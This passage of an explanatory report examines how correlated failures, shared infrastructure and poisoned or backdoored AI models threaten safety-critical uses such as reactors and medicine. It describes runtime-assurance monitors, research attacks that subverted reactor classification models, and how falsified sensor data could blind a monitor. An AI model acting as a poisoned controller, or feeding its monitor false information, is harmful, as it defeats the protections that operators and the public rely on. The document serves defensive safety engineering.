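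√((1 + 2r) / 3)

With r = 0.77, this is 0.92, so consulting three models reduces the error by only 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

Even these correlations can understate the danger, because they compare models two at a time, and no vote can give the right answer when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions, every model was wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as calculations from pairs predicted. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was almost always right. Advice to a doctor or a control-room operator is usually open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how reliable a group of models is.

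All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes rather than poisoning. A backdoor that an insider plants at one company would not normally appear in a competitor's model, so using several suppliers could protect a service well against that attack, though less well against poisoned web pages.

### Three chatbots out of service on one morning

Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same equipment. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. The companies' statements in the table come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The times come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which reproduce the companies' status reports, and from Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

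| Service | Trouble began (Pacific Time) | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About 6:30 a.m. | About 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | Fixed at 8:17 a.m., but OpenAI did not close a report of further errors until 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

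Ticong calculates that all three were affected for 93 minutes, counting OpenAI's trouble as continuous from 7:43 until Claude recovered. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was 34 minutes.

A shared data centre is the obvious candidate for a common cause of two of the outages, though nobody has confirmed one. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's chips in a Memphis data centre. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". OpenAI's routing error may have been a coincidence, since Epoch AI does not list OpenAI among the centre's users.

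A hospital that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup would have lost both for nearly three hours. The two models come from competing companies, so a buyer who did not check where each one ran would have considered them independent. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a task to see whether staff can complete it with the backup. This test can reveal missing permissions or untrained staff, but it would not have revealed the shared data centre, because the backup would have worked normally during the test.

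### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance avoids the problem of finding a second AI model with different faults, because its backup is not an AI model at all. It works as follows:

1. Engineers define a safe range, such as limits on a reactor's temperature and pressure.
2. A complex controller, which may be an AI model, runs the plant.
3. A separate monitor repeatedly checks that the plant is within the safe range and that the backup could still keep it there.
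4. If the backup might soon be unable to do so, the monitor gives it control. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
5. The backup stays in control until the plant is stable and a person approves a return to the complex controller.

The monitor has to act before the plant reaches the limit. Suppose that the temperature can rise by at most 2°C a second, the monitor checks it every second, and the backup needs 5 seconds to stop the rise. The safety margin must then be at least

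2 × (1 + 5) = 12°C

If the limit is 350°C, the backup has to take over at 338°C. A larger margin is safer but interrupts normal operation more often.

The monitor reacts to the state of the plant, so it responds the same way to a poisoned model as to an unpoisoned one that makes a mistake. It does not require anyone to detect a backdoor or identify its trigger.

Aviation has used similar designs for decades. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller has a simpler backup based on the older 747. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system protects against pilots'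 mistakes rather than an AI model's, but like a backup for an AI model, it has to decide when to take over.

An automatic override can also cause accidents. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall, but it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it when there was no danger of a stall, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

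Attackers can falsify sensor readings. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing operators recordings of normal operation. It did not involve AI, but a monitor that received the same recordings would also have missed the damage. A monitor for an AI system therefore needs its own sensors and wiring that neither the model nor its supplier can alter.

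A reactor suits this approach because a few physical quantities describe most of its safe range, and shutting down is nearly always the safer choice. However, the fuel still needs cooling after shutdown because it initially releases about 6% of full power as heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled nearly all the backup diesel generators, and three cores melted. The generators failed together because of their location, so an operator also has to ensure that no single hazard, including a poisoned model, can disable the cooling equipment or its power supply.

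An attacker could also exploit the safety shutdown. A model that pushed several reactors towards their limits at the same moment would make them all shut down. Losing four 1,000 MW reactors would remove 4,000 MW, far more than the 1,000 MW reserve in the earlier grid example, so the grid might be at risk even though each reactor was safe.

Medical advice rarely has such a clear safe range. No sensor can detect a wrong diagnosis, and withholding treatment may be as dangerous as giving the wrong one. The method can work for narrower tasks, such as enforcing dose limits. Some insulin pumps stop delivering insulin when the patient's blood sugar gets too low.

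### Attacks on reactor models, and what regulators say

Developers of small and advanced reactors want to operate some of them remotely or autonomously, which may give machine learning a larger role. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), an Idaho National Laboratory report, investigates how an attacker might exploit this. In such a reactor, software would use sensor readings to classify events such as the loss of a coolant pump and recommend a response.

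The laboratory gave research teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University six scenarios. The scenarios included poisoning a model that runs on a programmable chip, planting a backdoor in the environment where engineers train models, and deceiving an access-control system with misleading inputs. Both teams subverted a test model, and the effects included misclassified plant events.

The teams worked with simulations and laboratory equipment, not an operating reactor. Their successful attacks show that the models were vulnerable, but not that an attacker could have caused an accident. If a model misclassified the loss of a pump as harmless, a conventional protection channel would still detect the low coolant flow and shut the reactor down. The attack would be much more serious if a developer had removed that channel or made it depend on the same model.

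Spirito and colleagues advise designers to protect training data and finished models, and to develop their own ability to attack them. They recommend that regulators oversee how developers design, validate and introduce models, and add cases of model tampering to the databases used to analyse incidents.

Regulators have not ruled out AI in safety functions. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC distinguishes levels of autonomy, from systems that give people information to systems that operate without them, and expects to scrutinize the higher levels more closely. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI. The principles build on existing safety engineering and base the necessary safeguards on the consequences of a failure and the system's degree of autonomy.

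This makes AI much easier to justify for planning maintenance than for deciding whether to shut a reactor down. A developer who wanted a model to make that decision would have to show how often it fails, which is difficult for rare events, and what would happen if every copy failed at once. The simplest safeguard against this shared failure is a conventional shutdown system that can overrule the model. The model would then be useful mainly for detecting problems before the plant reached the fixed limits.

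### Analysing failures that somebody chooses

Engineers look for weak points with two standard methods, and both need changes to cover attacks. In one, failure mode and effects analysis, they list each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences. Many companies score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to address first.

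Suppose that a model could miss a shutdown for one very rare combination of readings. The failure is extremely severe but rare and fairly easy to detect, so engineers score it

10 × 1 × 2 = 20

A company that acts only on scores above 100 would ignore it. But an attacker who can produce that combination can make the failure happen at will, and can also try to conceal it. The score then becomes

10 × 10 × 9 = 900

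For each component, the analysis should record who could change it, what else they could change with the same access, and whether anyone would notice. The frequency of accidents is no longer relevant.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with a disaster and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose that a reactor fails to shut down only if the main channels fail, the different backup fails and the operators do not shut it down by hand. If the failures are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities:

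| Failure | In an accident | Attacker has poisoned the channels' model | The same model also controls the operators' displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channels | 0.000053 | 1 | 1 |
| Different backup | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Operators | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the last column, the attacker defeats two of the three protections by corrupting one model. The tree needs to show that connection, because otherwise the operators appear in it as an independent safeguard even though they are looking at false information.

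If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and the channels miss 53 in a million, they would miss one about every 19,000 years. An attacker could cause the emergency and disable the channels at the same time, so multiplying the frequency of emergencies by the channels' failure probability would not be valid. Analysts also usually discard combinations of failures too improbable to affect the total, but an attacker might choose one of them.

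Nobody can reliably estimate how often attackers will poison a reactor's software, so analysts should not put an invented probability into the tree. Nuclear security already has an alternative in the "design basis threat", a regulator's description of the attackers that a plant must be able to resist. Operators have to show that their defences would work against those attackers. For AI, a regulator could specify an attacker who has corrupted every copy of one supplier's model and can choose when the copies fail. The designer would then have to show that the reactor would still shut down and stay cool.
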